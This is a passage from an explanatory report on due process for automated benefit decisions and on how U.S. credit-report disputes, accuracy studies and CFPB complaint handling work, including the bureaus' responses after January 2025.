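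The government must disclose the evidence it relied on so that the person can show it is untrue, which saves her from having to reconstruct the case against her. Even in *Mathews*, Eldridge could have had a friend or relative read his entire file, although a rule that Powell called curious barred him from reading the medical reports himself. Disclosure may be all a person needs to contest a false database match, but it does less for someone facing a statistical model. In *Contestability*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues that contesting a model's decision requires both the source code and the training data, which may contain other people's private information. A person would need an expert to interpret the code and data, and *Goldberg* does not require the agency to pay for one.

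The interim relief at stake in both cases is continued benefits, and its value depends on whether a person who loses has to repay them. The *Goldberg* Court assumed that welfare recipients would seldom be able to repay. The disability statute allowed the government to ask for a refund or deduct the money from later benefits, unless the person was not at fault and recovery would defeat the purpose of the programme or be unfair. Congress has since let people in Eldridge's position choose to keep their benefits until the hearing decision, but those who lose owe the money unless the agency waives the debt. This option protects people who are sure of winning, but someone with a good though uncertain case may decline it, especially as the possible debt grows with every month the agency takes to decide.

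The agency also has to pay for a decision-maker who took no part in the original decision, and who must state the reasons for the new decision and the evidence behind it. It does not have to pay for the recipient's lawyer. Under *Goldberg*, she has only the right to bring one. *Lifting Burdens* (2008), by Lisa Brodoff, draws on her experience as Washington State's chief administrative law judge and on a year of the state's figures on welfare hearings. Attorneys appeared in 112 of 11,722 hearing requests. Of the 1,736 people who received a hearing, 16% had representation.

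### Who has to prove eligibility

*Goldberg* left open who should win if the evidence at the hearing is evenly balanced. The leading case on that point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), decided eight days after *Mathews*. New York refused one kind of welfare for 75 days to anyone who had quit a job to get it. The law presumed this motive in anyone who applied within 75 days of quitting, unless the applicant produced evidence against it. The applicants argued that about $3.10 a day plus a housing allowance tempted nobody, and that it is hard to prove one's own state of mind.

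The Court upheld the law without dissent, reasoning that the presumption only restated the normal rule that applicants must prove they qualify. It acknowledged that the burden of proof often determines the outcome, but held that who bears it is normally not a constitutional question outside criminal law. The state also did not have to pay anything before a hearing. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, so a new applicant whom a system wrongly refuses goes without payments while waiting. In New York, the hearing decision could take 90 days, longer than the penalty itself, although a successful applicant would receive retroactive payments.

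The Court said that New York had no incentive to refuse people wrongly, because a refusal overturned on appeal gains the state nothing and wastes money on procedure. This step in its reasoning is weak, because the state keeps the money when people don't appeal a wrongful refusal.

Legislatures and agencies may place the burden elsewhere. Brodoff proposes that the government should have to justify every denial, reduction, termination or demand for repayment of need-based benefits by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. She argues that a more active judge or a free lawyer would not fully make up for recipients' poor health, limited education and lack of information. The proposal is strongest for terminations, where the agency has already found the person eligible and claims that something has changed. It is harder to defend for first applications,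 because the agency would have to prove facts about a new applicant's income that the applicant could document more easily. But when a decision depends on the agency's own software, the agency has the documents.

### How automation changes the three factors

Automation may leave a person with less to fall back on when a benefit stops, even though the loss of that benefit is the same. Powell relied on the likelihood that other programmes would help, but if several programmes draw on the same data, one false match can end all of them at once. *Mathews* already contained an example, because the main welfare programme for disabled people used the same definition of disability as disability insurance. A person whom the agency wrongly found to have recovered failed the test for both.

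The risk of error changes more because software repeats its faults across many cases. A safeguard that catches one of these faults is therefore worth more than one that catches a caseworker's single misjudgment. Suppose software ends 40,000 people's benefits in a year, and a fault makes 2,000 of those decisions wrong. A $200,000 test that finds the fault before launch costs $5 per decision, or $100 for each wrongful termination it prevents. Giving all 40,000 people a $100 hearing would cost $4 million, and hearing officers who trusted the software's output might miss the fault every time.

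An agency can also build some safeguards once for everybody, which changes the government's burden. A notice that prints the data behind each refusal costs roughly as much to design for 100 people as for 100,000. Powell's argument from cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse such safeguards. It may become a better reason to refuse hearings, since software makes adverse decisions cheap to issue without making hearings any cheaper. As an example of how far volume can rise, Marcus and colleagues report that debt collection lawsuits in California grew from roughly 30,000 to about 250,000 in the first decade of the century. They think automated preparation of lawsuits is a leading cause of the wider growth in such cases, alongside rising debt and unstable incomes.

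Legal doctrine poses another obstacle because the government normally owes no individual procedure when it acts on more than a few people at once, as *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* explains. An agency could argue that the formula in its software is a general rule of this kind. The better view is probably that choosing the formula is a general act, but applying it to one woman's income or medical history is not. On this view, she could demand a hearing on whether her data are right, but perhaps not on whether the formula is sensible. Bellovin notes that some courts have dealt with the formula under a different law, treating the installation of new software as a change in regulations that the agency must announce beforehand.

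### People who differ from the average

Powell wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Critics object that this undervalues the people least able to defend themselves. The evidence in *Mathews* gives this objection some support. Disabled workers' families had average liquid savings of $4,862, but the median was $940, about four months of the median family's income. Families had to wait more than a year for a decision.

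Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss understates expected harm when the people most likely to suffer errors also lose the most from each one. Suppose half of recipients can answer an agency's letters well, suffer errors 2% of the time, and lose $500 from each error. The other half cannot answer well, suffer errors 10% of the time, and lose $5,000 from each. The average error rate is 6% and the average loss is $2,750, so multiplying them gives an expected harm of $165 per person. The true figure is $255. A court that uses the two averages will undervalue a safeguard by about a third, even if it knows both exactly.

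The *Mathews* test does not force courts to ignore differences between recipients. Powell's opinion repeated the statement in *Goldberg* that a hearing must suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Defenders of averages argue that an agency can't design a procedure for each recipient and that finding out who needs more help takes money, but software makes some adjustments cheap. An agency that already records a person's language or disability can have its system send her a different notice or prompt a caseworker to call. The objection is therefore stronger against the way courts have applied the test than against weighing costs at all.

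Agencies have been slow to adjust their procedures even for large groups. According to Jason Parkin's *Adaptable Due Process* (2012), many of the safeguards that agencies adopted in the 1970s remain virtually unchanged, although the 1996 federal welfare law increased the share of recipients with jobs. Recipients who work may lose a day's pay to attend a hearing during working hours.

People don't always receive the process that a court opinion says the government owes them. Marcus and colleagues make this point about state courts, where people sued over debts or rent have nearly every formal right on the *Goldberg* list. Roughly nine in ten debt defendants never answer the lawsuit, and 40 to 50% of tenants facing eviction fail to appear or respond. Many of them do owe the money and have no reason to defend the case. But in Los Angeles, where staff attorneys check certain debt cases before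 the court enters a default judgment, a later review found that more than 10% of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or substantially reduced the amount. Another 30% had problems serious enough to require amendment or refiling. These defendants faced creditors rather than benefits agencies, so the rates don't carry over to benefits cases. They do show that errors can be frequent when people have a full set of rights but few use them.

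Marcus and colleagues want due process to require more of the institution in such cases. Judges would draw out the relevant facts, as Judge Henry Friendly suggested in the 1970s, and courts would monitor their own error rates, in line with Mashaw's work on quality control. Marcus and colleagues find support in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a father had been jailed for not paying child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a free lawyer, but that the state had to provide substitute safeguards, such as asking about his ability to pay. This shifted part of the work of making his case to the court. The ruling gives their theory some support, but so far it has not established a general rule.

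### Where constitutional protection stops

Due process does not bind private companies. The credit bureaus that reported another person's loan as Rebecca Sheppard's did not owe her a constitutional hearing, and a bank or employer whose software turns someone down does not owe that person one either. In the private sector, people have the rights that statutes give them, such as the right to dispute a credit report.

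The Constitution requires the government to follow a procedure but does not guarantee a correct result. The *Lavine* Court said that even an "inordinately large number" of wrong initial refusals would not make New York's application process unconstitutional. Damages are also hard to get, because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court and officials are personally liable only if they violated clearly established rights. A successful claimant can usually expect an order for better procedure and any benefits the agency owes her, but she bears the cost of any eviction or untreated illness that resulted from the error.

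Even getting a court order can take years. In *Williams v. Reed*, unemployed workers in Alabama sued to make the state process their claims faster. Some had waited months for a decision during the coronavirus pandemic, and one man lost his claim because he missed a deadline while on a ventilator, according to court documents described by Newsday. Alabama's courts dismissed the suit because the workers had not finished the administrative process they said was too slow. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, in an opinion by Kavanaugh (2025). It took no position on whether the delays were unlawful, the National Law Review reported, so by February 2025 the workers had won only the right to continue their suit. Few people could pay for such a case themselves, and nonprofits carry part of the cost of enforcing these rights. One is the National Health Law Program, which regularly sues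 over notices and hearings in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

European administrative law imposes similar duties to give reasons and hear the person affected, but it extends them more readily to new applicants. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) uses an example drawn from a real Dutch case to compare how different countries would treat a restaurant owner who applies for pandemic aid through an online platform. The platform displays a page saying that she is ineligible, gives no reason, and does not let her correct her entries. Conticelli concludes that a refusal with neither reasons nor a hearing would probably be open to administrative or judicial review. The applicant may first have to establish that a web page counts as a decision.

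Some European rules also limit what an agency may automate. Catalonia and Andalusia allow full automation only for decisions that involve no discretion. Italian courts, however, have held that algorithms can serve the constitutional principle of sound administration. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and unlike American due process, it applies to companies as well as governments. Countries still disagree about how much of a private vendor's algorithm the person affected may see.

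## Credit-report disputes: the procedure and the accuracy studies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives consumers the right to dispute a credit report and requires bureaus to investigate disputes. In 1996 Congress placed a similar duty on furnishers, which supply the bureaus with data. This is one of the oldest systems for contesting automated records about people, and probably the largest. The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) reported that each of the three big bureaus kept files on more than 200 million adults, and that about 10,000 furnishers sent in data on 1.3 billion accounts every month. Representative James Clyburn (2022), who chaired a House subcommittee that investigated the bureaus, obtained figures showing that consumers disputed almost 112 million entries in 2021.

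### One dispute from letter to reply

Suppose a woman's credit report shows a missed credit card payment, but her bank statement proves she paid on time. She can write to the bureau, the card company that furnished the entry, or both. Each company that receives her dispute must investigate unless it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, in which case it has five business days to tell her so and say what information it still needs.

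Some companies have set extra conditions before they would investigate a dispute. The CFPB's *Reasonable investigation of consumer reporting disputes* (2022) describes bureaus that insisted on a recent copy of the person's report, and companies that accepted disputes only on their own forms. The agency warned that regulators could sue over such demands.

A bureau may also discard her letter if it suspects that someone else sent it. Bureaus do not have to investigate disputes from third parties who lack the consumer's permission, and Clyburn found that Equifax and TransUnion discarded at least 13.8 million disputes between 2019 and 2021 because they suspected such a sender. Experian did not keep count. It looked for letters with similar ink, fonts or wording, while TransUnion told staff in a guide to watch for several envelopes of the same size, colour and type. The CFPB found that bureaus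 had dismissed legitimate complaints from consumers who used the CFPB's own template letter.

Once the bureau accepts the dispute, it has five business days to notify the card company. It does this through e-OSCAR, an electronic system the bureaus created for the purpose. The bureau fills in a standard form with one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute. In 2012, according to the CFPB, only 26% of disputes sent this way carried any explanatory text. The bureaus generally did not pass on mailed documents, and people who disputed online or by phone had no way to send any. The card company in this example would have learned that the woman disputed a late payment but would not have seen her bank statement. The National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice* criticized the same practice in 2009, adding that dispute workers did little more than choose codes and never contacted the consumer.

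More evidence now reaches furnishers, though it helps only if they review it. By September 2013 the bureaus had begun to forward images of documents, and the CFPB told furnishers that they had to review them. Cento Law's *What is an ACDV?* explains that the form can hold codes, a short narrative and attached images. The statute requires a bureau to pass on "all relevant information", and the CFPB said in 2022 that a bureau would struggle to prove it had done so without at least sending an image of a key document such as a bank statement.

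The card company then compares the dispute with its own records, which it can do from its own software without opening e-OSCAR. The comparison works well for copying mistakes, such as a payment that the company recorded correctly but the bureau attached to the wrong file. But if the company's own records are wrong, it looks up the same false entry and confirms it. The woman's bank statement may be the only evidence in the process that doesn't come from the company's records.

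If the card company changes or deletes the entry, e-OSCAR sends the change to every bureau that receives the company's data, so one successful dispute can correct all three reports.

The bureau's 30-day deadline becomes 45 days if the woman sends more information in the meantime, according to the Federal Trade Commission, another federal consumer protection agency (FTC 2006). If the bureau misses the deadline, it must delete the entry. It then has five business days to send her the result. She has no right of appeal within the system, but she can dispute the entry again, complain to the CFPB or sue. Syed Ejaz (2021), testifying for the nonprofit Consumer Reports, asked Congress to create a right of appeal.

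In 2021 Equifax and TransUnion each left a little over half of disputed items unchanged, and Experian left about 48% unchanged. TransUnion deleted 24% of disputed items, while the other two each deleted about 5%. The three companies get much of their data from the same furnishers, so a gap that wide probably reflects their procedures more than the merits of the disputes. The companies updated the remaining items, which may not have helped the consumer. Experian told the subcommittee that an update might only add a recent payment.

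### What "reasonable" has meant in court

The statute requires a "reasonable" reinvestigation and leaves courts to decide what that involves. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), someone had opened credit cards in a college student's name, and TransUnion had done little more than ask the card issuers to confirm their data. A federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to look beyond its source, depending on whether the consumer has warned it that the source may be unreliable and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm a false entry could do. The second factor is essentially Posner's comparison of direct costs and error costs, applied to a single file.

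*Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004) extended the standard to furnishers. The bank said Linda Johnson owed the balance on a card account that she said was her husband's. Bank staff checked her details against a computer summary and confirmed the debt without looking for the original application. The court upheld a jury verdict in her favour and rejected the bank's argument that a cursory check was enough. The CFPB still relied on the case in 2022.

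In *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2009), another appeals court judged a furnisher's investigation by what the bureau had told it about the dispute. A furnisher that receives only a code can therefore defend a superficial check more easily than one that receives a bank statement. The consumer then has to pursue the bureau for leaving the evidence out.

A credit bureau must delete any entry it can't verify, but federal appeals courts have generally required a consumer who sues to show that the entry was inaccurate before they consider whether the bureau's investigation was reasonable. A bureau that barely checked can still win if the consumer can't prove the error. She may have to prove a negative, such as that she never opened an account, while the lender holds the application form.

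Courts have also divided over disputes about whether a debt is legally valid. In *DeAndrade v. Trans Union* (2008), a homeowner said that fraud had made a mortgage on his report invalid. The court treated this as a legal question between him and the lender that TransUnion did not have to resolve. The reasoning has some force, because a clerk at a bureau can't hear witnesses or interpret a disputed contract. Also, if bureaus deleted every debt whose contract was contested, people who owed money could easily hide their debts from lenders.

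But almost any debt can raise a legal question. Who signed for the loan on Rebecca Sheppard's report is a factual question, but who is liable for it is arguably a legal one. In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), the bureau had reported that a woman owed a final payment of about $19,000 on a leased car. She said the lease only gave her an option to buy the car at that price. A lower court called this a legal dispute and ruled against her. The appeals court set that ruling aside, saying that no fixed line separates legal from factual errors and that the test is whether the error is "objectively and readily verifiable".

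The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (June 2026) objects to both approaches. It argues that if information nobody can verify has to come off the report, a court that demands a verifiable error puts the burden on the wrong party. The Center cites a Florida case in which an identity thief pleaded guilty, the bureau and the card company still refused to remove the debt, and the court sided with the companies. The Center is an advocate and picks the worst cases, but its reading fits the words of the statute better. In practice, the legal-dispute doctrine sends the consumer to court against her creditor before the bureau has to do anything, so she has to contest the same debt twice. During the Biden administration, the CFPB took the first step towards a rule against the doctrine but ran out of time, and the Center now wants the states to act.

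### The time each side spends

Based on Clyburn's figures, TransUnion's 171 dispute workers had about 32 seconds for each disputed item in 2021. This assumes that each worked 2,000 hours (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), for a total of 20.5 million minutes. The estimate is generous because the 171 include everyone who spent any time on disputes or CFPB complaints, and some had other duties. At a labour cost of $30 an hour, 32 seconds costs 27 cents.

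The other two bureaus reported their hours directly, although Equifax's are estimates.

| 2021 | Staff | Items in dispute | Staff time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 1,040 | 36.2 million | 69 seconds |
| Experian | 730 | 37.4 million | 21 seconds |
| TransUnion | 171 | 37.9 million | At most 32 seconds, assuming 2,000 hours each |

TransUnion therefore had far fewer workers than Experian, but not necessarily less time for each item. These averages also hide a good deal of variation, since software probably handles most disputes from start to finish while a minority get several minutes of someone's time. Experian said its staff spent about seven minutes on a dispute, and at that rate its staff's total hours would cover only 1.9 million disputes. If Experian's disputes contained between two and three items each, as Equifax's did, it received more than 14 million disputes, and roughly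 seven in eight never reached a person. In *Cushman*, a quarter of a century earlier, the court noted that TransUnion expected its clerks to complete ten investigations an hour.

Furnishers do much of the checking. In 2021 TransUnion referred 80% of disputes to them, Equifax 62% and Experian 54%. The table omits the furnishers' time because no comparable figures exist. Equifax had 1,300 dispute workers in 2019 and attributed the later fall in their number to automation. In a report on the bureaus' handling of complaints, the CFPB (2023) advised companies to check whether such automation moves the burden onto consumers.

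Few measurements exist of the time and money consumers spend on disputes. The main accuracy studies counted errors, corrections and score changes, but not hours or money spent. As a rough comparison, Equifax's staff spent about 700,000 hours on nearly 14 million disputes, or three minutes for each. Consumers put more time into these disputes than Equifax did if finding an error, writing a letter, and copying and sending the documents took them more than three minutes on average. Credit repair firms that send the same letter many times may lower that average, but probably not the time that people like Sheppard spend.

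### How many reports are wrong

In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. The agency ran two pilots, and in the second (FTC 2008), 7 of 128 people had confirmed material errors. For the main study, which it sent to Congress in December 2012, researchers recruited 1,001 people whose demographics and credit scores matched those of the public. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the method to a Senate subcommittee. A trained study associate helped each person check their reports for errors that could affect their credit standing. Anyone who found an error was encouraged to dispute it. The researchers then obtained new reports, and Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, calculated new scores.

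Of the 1,001 participants:

- 262 (26%) found a potentially material error and disputed it.
- 206 (21%) had some change made to a report as a result.
- 129 (13%) had a change in their credit score.
- About 5% moved into a better risk tier, the bands that lenders use to set prices.

These results are the source of the familiar statement that one consumer in five has a verified error and one in twenty has a serious one. The FTC reported that only one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

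The FTC counted an error as "verified" whenever the bureau changed the report, which is an imperfect test. According to Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, some furnishers change whatever a consumer disputes, which would make reports look less accurate than they are. Others trust their own records even when the consumer has evidence, which would hide real errors. Nobody knows which practice is more common. Participants probably also missed some errors, even with help.

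The three bureaus had commissioned a rival study, which Turner and his colleagues ran for the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC). According to American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says*, the researchers surveyed 2,338 people in 2010 and found that 0.93% had disputes that raised a score by 25 points or more. About 0.5% had a score change large enough to affect their access to credit, a tenth of the FTC's figure for serious errors.

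Much of the gap arises because the FTC's best-known figures are shares of people, while PERC's are shares of reports. If ten people have three reports each and two of them each find an error in one report, 20% of the people have an error but only 7% of the reports do. Participants in the PERC study were also less likely to dispute the errors they found, so PERC later estimated what would have happened if those people had disputed and succeeded as often as those who did.

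| Result of disputes | FTC, share of people | FTC, share of reports | PERC, share of reports | PERC, adjusted for people who did not dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score change (people) or increase (reports) | 13% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Change (people) or increase (reports) of about 25 points or more | 5% | 2% | Just under 1% | 1.9% |
| Better risk tier | 5% | 2.2% | Just under 0.6% | 1.2% |

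Counting reports instead of people cuts the FTC's serious-error rate by a little more than half, and adjusting for people who did not dispute doubles PERC's. The two rates then differ by less than a factor of two. Different scoring formulas and risk tiers may explain some of that difference, and the FTC's use of study associates may explain some of the rest.

PERC gave its participants a guidebook but no personal help. It argued that coaching might deter people who were short of time or embarrassed about their debts, and might lead some to report accurate but awkward entries as errors. This sampling concern is reasonable, but uncoached people may also overlook real errors. PERC responds more convincingly to the suspicion that the bureaus favored its participants. Two of the three bureaus could not tell which disputes came from the study, and the results were similar at all three.

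Which rate matters depends on how lenders use the reports. For a car lender that buys one report, the rate per report matters. A mortgage lender that takes the middle or average of three scores will often avoid the effect of one bad report. In the FTC's study, 4.1% of people had at least one score change by 30 points or more, but only 1.6% had an average change that large. The rate per person is a better guide to whether a consumer will ever have an error to fix. Even at PERC's lowest rate, each bureau would have about a million seriously wrong files.

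Consumer Reports has found more errors in studies where volunteers checked their own reports. In 2021 more than a third of its volunteers reported at least one error. Sandler (2021), in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, notes that only 11% had errors in their account information. Many of the other errors were in personal details such as names and addresses, which do not directly lower a score. In 2024 Consumer Reports repeated the exercise with the nonprofit WorkMoney, and 44% of participants reported an error, including 27% who reported a serious one. People who suspect a problem may be more likely to volunteer, and nobody tested these errors by disputing them. Sandler, who works at the CFPB, thinks the 2021 figure for account errors is nonetheless probably too low, because the volunteers came disproportionately from groups with fewer errors.

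Older studies ranged even more widely. A consumer group reported in 2004 that 79% of the reports it surveyed contained errors. A 1992 study for the bureaus' trade association implied that report errors caused the refusal of 0.24% of credit applicants. It based that figure on the 8% of refused applicants who had asked to see their reports. The study counted every unchallenged decision as correct, as the government did with its 3.3% figure in *Mathews*.

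### People who stop disputing

In a follow-up, the FTC's contractor interviewed 121 of the 179 participants whose disputes had failed at least in part. According to the FTC, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, while 84 still believed that their reports contained an error. Of those 84, 38 planned to continue, 42 planned to give up and four were undecided. If the participants the contractor did not reach were similar, about 62 of the original 1,001 (6%) gave up while still believing that a report was wrong, after a trained associate had helped them find the error.

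In 40% of the abandoned disputes, the person said that the error was unimportant or that they were not interested in pursuing it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). In another 23%, the person did not have enough time. Poor communication may also have led people to give up, since 49 of the 121 did not recall any notice that the bureau had refused to change the entry. Of the 56 who did recall one, 29 said that it gave no explanation. The FTC accepted that some people may have forgotten the notice or thrown it away as junk mail. Of 202 people who had won their disputes, only two had a deleted entry reappear a year later.

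These numbers are small, and they leave out anyone who never disputed. In the FTC's first pilot, a woman with a material error said she was a single mother of twins and could not find the time to file. Sandler examined a large sample of credit records for the flags that furnishers attach to disputed accounts, and found them on 2.8% of car loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods, compared with 0.8% in mostly white ones. People with low credit scores also had more flags. The flags alone don't show whether these people suffer more errors or see their reports more often, because a lender that refuses someone over a credit report has to tell them so.

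Accounts had been on people's reports for an average of more than two years before a flag appeared, and student loans for nearly three. Some of the errors may have been recent, but others had probably gone unnoticed for much of that time. Turner and colleagues suggest planting known errors in reports to see which ones consumers spot. That would help measure how many people overlook a mistake, but researchers would still have to ask people why they did nothing about a mistake they had noticed.

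## Credit-report disputes: what complaint data and lawsuits show

When a consumer complains to the CFPB after a failed dispute, the credit bureau has up to 60 days to answer. Credit bureaus used to answer these complaints under the threat of CFPB fines, but in early 2025 that threat changed abruptly, and differently for each company. Equifax came under a binding order, TransUnion avoided one, and Experian was sued. Comparing the three companies before and after these changes gives some idea of whether supervision makes a credit bureau do more of the work of correcting errors.

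### Equifax, TransUnion and Experian after January 2025

Equifax settled with the CFPB a few days before President Trump took office. According to the law firm Goodwin, the agency found that Equifax had failed to investigate disputes properly, let deleted entries return to people's files, and deferred too readily to furnishers. The company agreed to pay a $15 million penalty, about a dollar for each dispute it received in 2021. The reforms it promised probably cost it more than the penalty. ProPublica reported that Equifax agreed to improve its online dispute form, avoid relying on faulty information from creditors, and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. It had about a year to make many of these changes and must comply for another five years.

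The CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it. TransUnion told investors in February 2025 that its talks with the agency had paused. That month the CFPB also dropped a 2022 lawsuit accusing TransUnion and one of its executives, John Danaher, of deceptive practices, Courthouse News (2025) reported. TransUnion had called the allegations meritless. The CFPB later ended an agreement meant to fix the company's delays in placing and removing credit freezes.

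The CFPB sued Experian on January 7, 2025, and has continued the case under new leadership. The agency alleges that Experian failed to tell furnishers about more than 2 million disputes, missed the deadline for investigating more than 100,000, and routinely accepted furnishers' replies even when it had evidence that they were unreliable sources. Experian says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page records that the court twice dismissed claims as too late but let the agency amend them, then denied a third request for dismissal in October 2025. As of July 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

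ProPublica calculated how often each company closed a complaint with relief, which usually means the company reported changing something in the consumer's file. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's began falling sharply that summer, and by October it was about half what it had been. Equifax's showed no similar decline.

The last two columns below come from the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) and cover January 2024 to June 2025. They concern people who complained about incorrect information or a bureau's investigation.

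| Bureau | Federal action | Complaints closed with relief | How often the bureau confirmed an earlier dispute | Usual time to answer a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Binding order from January 2025 | Largely steady | About 37% | Around 40 days |
| TransUnion | Planned action never brought; 2022 lawsuit dropped | Down by about half by October 2025 | About 30% | About 40 days |
| Experian | Lawsuit since January 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | About 90% or more | Nearly 60 days |

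### Whether supervision explains the difference

Equifax may have kept helping people because it had to, and the other two may have stopped once they could, but the Equifax order only partly supports this explanation. The order concerns disputes and does not specifically mention complaints that arrive through the CFPB. Disputes and complaints overlap, since most people who complain say they have already disputed the entry, and Equifax had agreed not to dismiss repeated disputes automatically. But the order did not require Equifax to maintain a particular rate of relief.

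Companies also choose the category under which they close a complaint. The CFPB said in June 2026 that companies had used different definitions of relief, so the bureaus' rates are not strictly comparable. Comparing one company's rates over time is less of a problem, unless it changed its definition. However, Experian made more use of administrative responses as its relief rate fell. These responses let a company return a complaint without addressing its substance, for example because it suspects that an unauthorised third party sent it, and the consumer then has to start again somewhere else.

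Growth in complaints could also explain the lower rates of relief. If the extra complaints had no merit, the rates would fall even if the bureaus treated genuine complaints exactly as before. But if Experian had helped as many people in 2025 as in 2024 while its complaints doubled, its rate would have fallen only from 20% to 10%. To reach 1%, its complaints would have had to grow twentyfold. Doubling could account for TransUnion's decline, although Equifax had much the same increase in complaints without a similar decline. The three bureaus receive complaints from many of the same people because the CFPB's form lets people complain about up to four companies at once.

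In its explanation to ProPublica, TransUnion said it had changed how it handles third-party complaints and now sends those with too little documentation to an internal channel. Some people whose complaints go there may still get help, but TransUnion does not publish the results.

According to the CFPB, the number of complaints closed with relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. This is more consistent with ProPublica's figures than it seems, because the rate of relief appears to have fallen. The three bureaus received about 2.5 million complaints in 2024 and gave relief in roughly half of them. If they received the same share of credit reporting complaints in 2025 as in 2024, their relief rate fell to between 39% and 46%, depending on whether one uses the CFPB's full count or its smaller public database.

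An earlier change supports the case for supervision. In 2021 all three bureaus answered most complaints with administrative responses. The CFPB criticised this in January 2022, and during that year all three switched to addressing the consumer's concern. Relief eventually rose to about ten times its 2020 rate. The bureaus' behaviour has changed twice along with the agency's attention.

Experian fits the theory least well, because its relief fell furthest while the CFPB was suing it. A company may respond more to an order it could violate than to a lawsuit that may take years, but three companies are too few to test this. Supervision probably makes bureaus correct more entries, though the figures don't show how many of those corrections were right. When a bureau deletes accurate debts to satisfy a regulator, lenders bear the cost and eventually pass some of it on to other borrowers.

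The CFPB's data on response times point to a different cause. Experian has taken nearly the full 60 days since early 2023, well before the change in administration. By mid-2025 all three bureaus averaged more than 50 days, so the order did not keep Equifax's responses fast. The agency also looked for identical or nearly identical replies, and separated out those a bureau had used more than 1,000 times. A stock reply may be enough for a stock complaint, but it does not tell a consumer who enclosed proof why the bureau found it insufficient.

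About 90% of these complainants said they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. Experian's records matched this, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Some consumers may be wrong or lying, and Equifax and TransUnion may be failing to match complaints with disputes. Experian may also be recording earlier disputes without checking. Dishonesty alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because people have no obvious reason to lie so much more about two of the bureaus than about the third.

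### The flood of complaints and who writes them

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) puts credit and consumer reporting at 5.8 million, or 88% of the total. In 2019 the agency received about 150,000 such complaints. Errors in credit files can't have multiplied that fast, so people must have become much more likely to complain, or others must be filing complaints for them.

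The CFPB faults credit repair firms for using its complaint portal as a business tool, social media influencers for urging their followers to file, and some companies for disputing accurate debts to try to raise people's scores. It also says that language models and AI agents let bad actors flood the system with "duplicative and spurious" submissions. Experian argued in a letter to the agency that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate and that the company should not have to answer individual ones.

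In Shavell's theory of appeals, the cost of filing deters people who know they have no case. Software that writes a complaint in seconds removes most of that cost for the sender, but the bureau still has to pay someone to read the complaint or risk ignoring a real error. A credit repair firm can then send thousands of complaints about accurate debts and make money if a few succeed.

ChatGPT can also help people with genuine complaints who write poorly or have no time to write a clear letter. But language models tend to repeat their phrasing, and Goodwin notes that the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share sentences. The CFPB raised this problem in early 2023. A consumer can therefore lose because her letter resembles other people's, much as earlier complainants did when they used the CFPB's own template.

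The National Consumer Law Center (2026) disputes that third parties account for most of the growth in complaints. It cites the CFPB's finding that only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 showed signs of an unauthorised sender. In 2022 the CFPB accused the bureaus of using "speculative criteria" to identify such senders and of denying people relief as a result. The Center adds that about 40 million people have errors in their reports, if the FTC's rate of one in five still holds. If everyone who complained in 2025 had filed once against each of the three bureaus, the 5.8 million complaints would have come from about 1.9 million people, fewer than 5% of those with an error.

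This shows that millions of complaints could be genuine, but it doesn't establish that they are. The 3% figure counts only senders who aroused suspicion, and it comes from the year before the largest increase. Neither the CFPB nor the industry has supported its claims by drawing a random sample of complaints, tracing who sent them and checking the disputed entries. Studying a few thousand complaints would cost little compared with answering millions, and would show how many complaints about real errors a stricter filter rejects.

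### What the new complaint rules cost

On January 27, 2026, the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, asked the CFPB to tell people to dispute errors with a bureau before complaining to the agency. About a week later, the CFPB added three pages of notices to its complaint form. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) describes the first as a warning in capital letters that consumers must dispute an error with the bureau before complaining. Consumers must also attest that they have done so and that 45 days have passed.

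The National Consumer Law Center estimates that reading the notices takes three minutes per complaint, which adds up to 300,000 hours a year across more than 6 million complaints. The total is probably too high, since one person may file several complaints in a session. The wait is likely a greater burden. Someone who waits 45 days, complains, and gets an answer on Experian's usual schedule will have waited about three and a half months in all, during which lenders can still see the error.

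The advice in the notices is partly useful to someone who has not yet disputed the entry. A consumer can sue a bureau for a poor investigation only if she disputed the entry with the bureau, and a complaint to the CFPB doesn't give her that right. But many complainants have problems that a dispute can't solve. In 2024, about 691,000 credit-reporting complaints (30%) concerned improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without permission. In 2025, 15,868 people complained about trouble submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone. The Center argues that the law doesn't require anyone to dispute first, and most people who complain say they already have.

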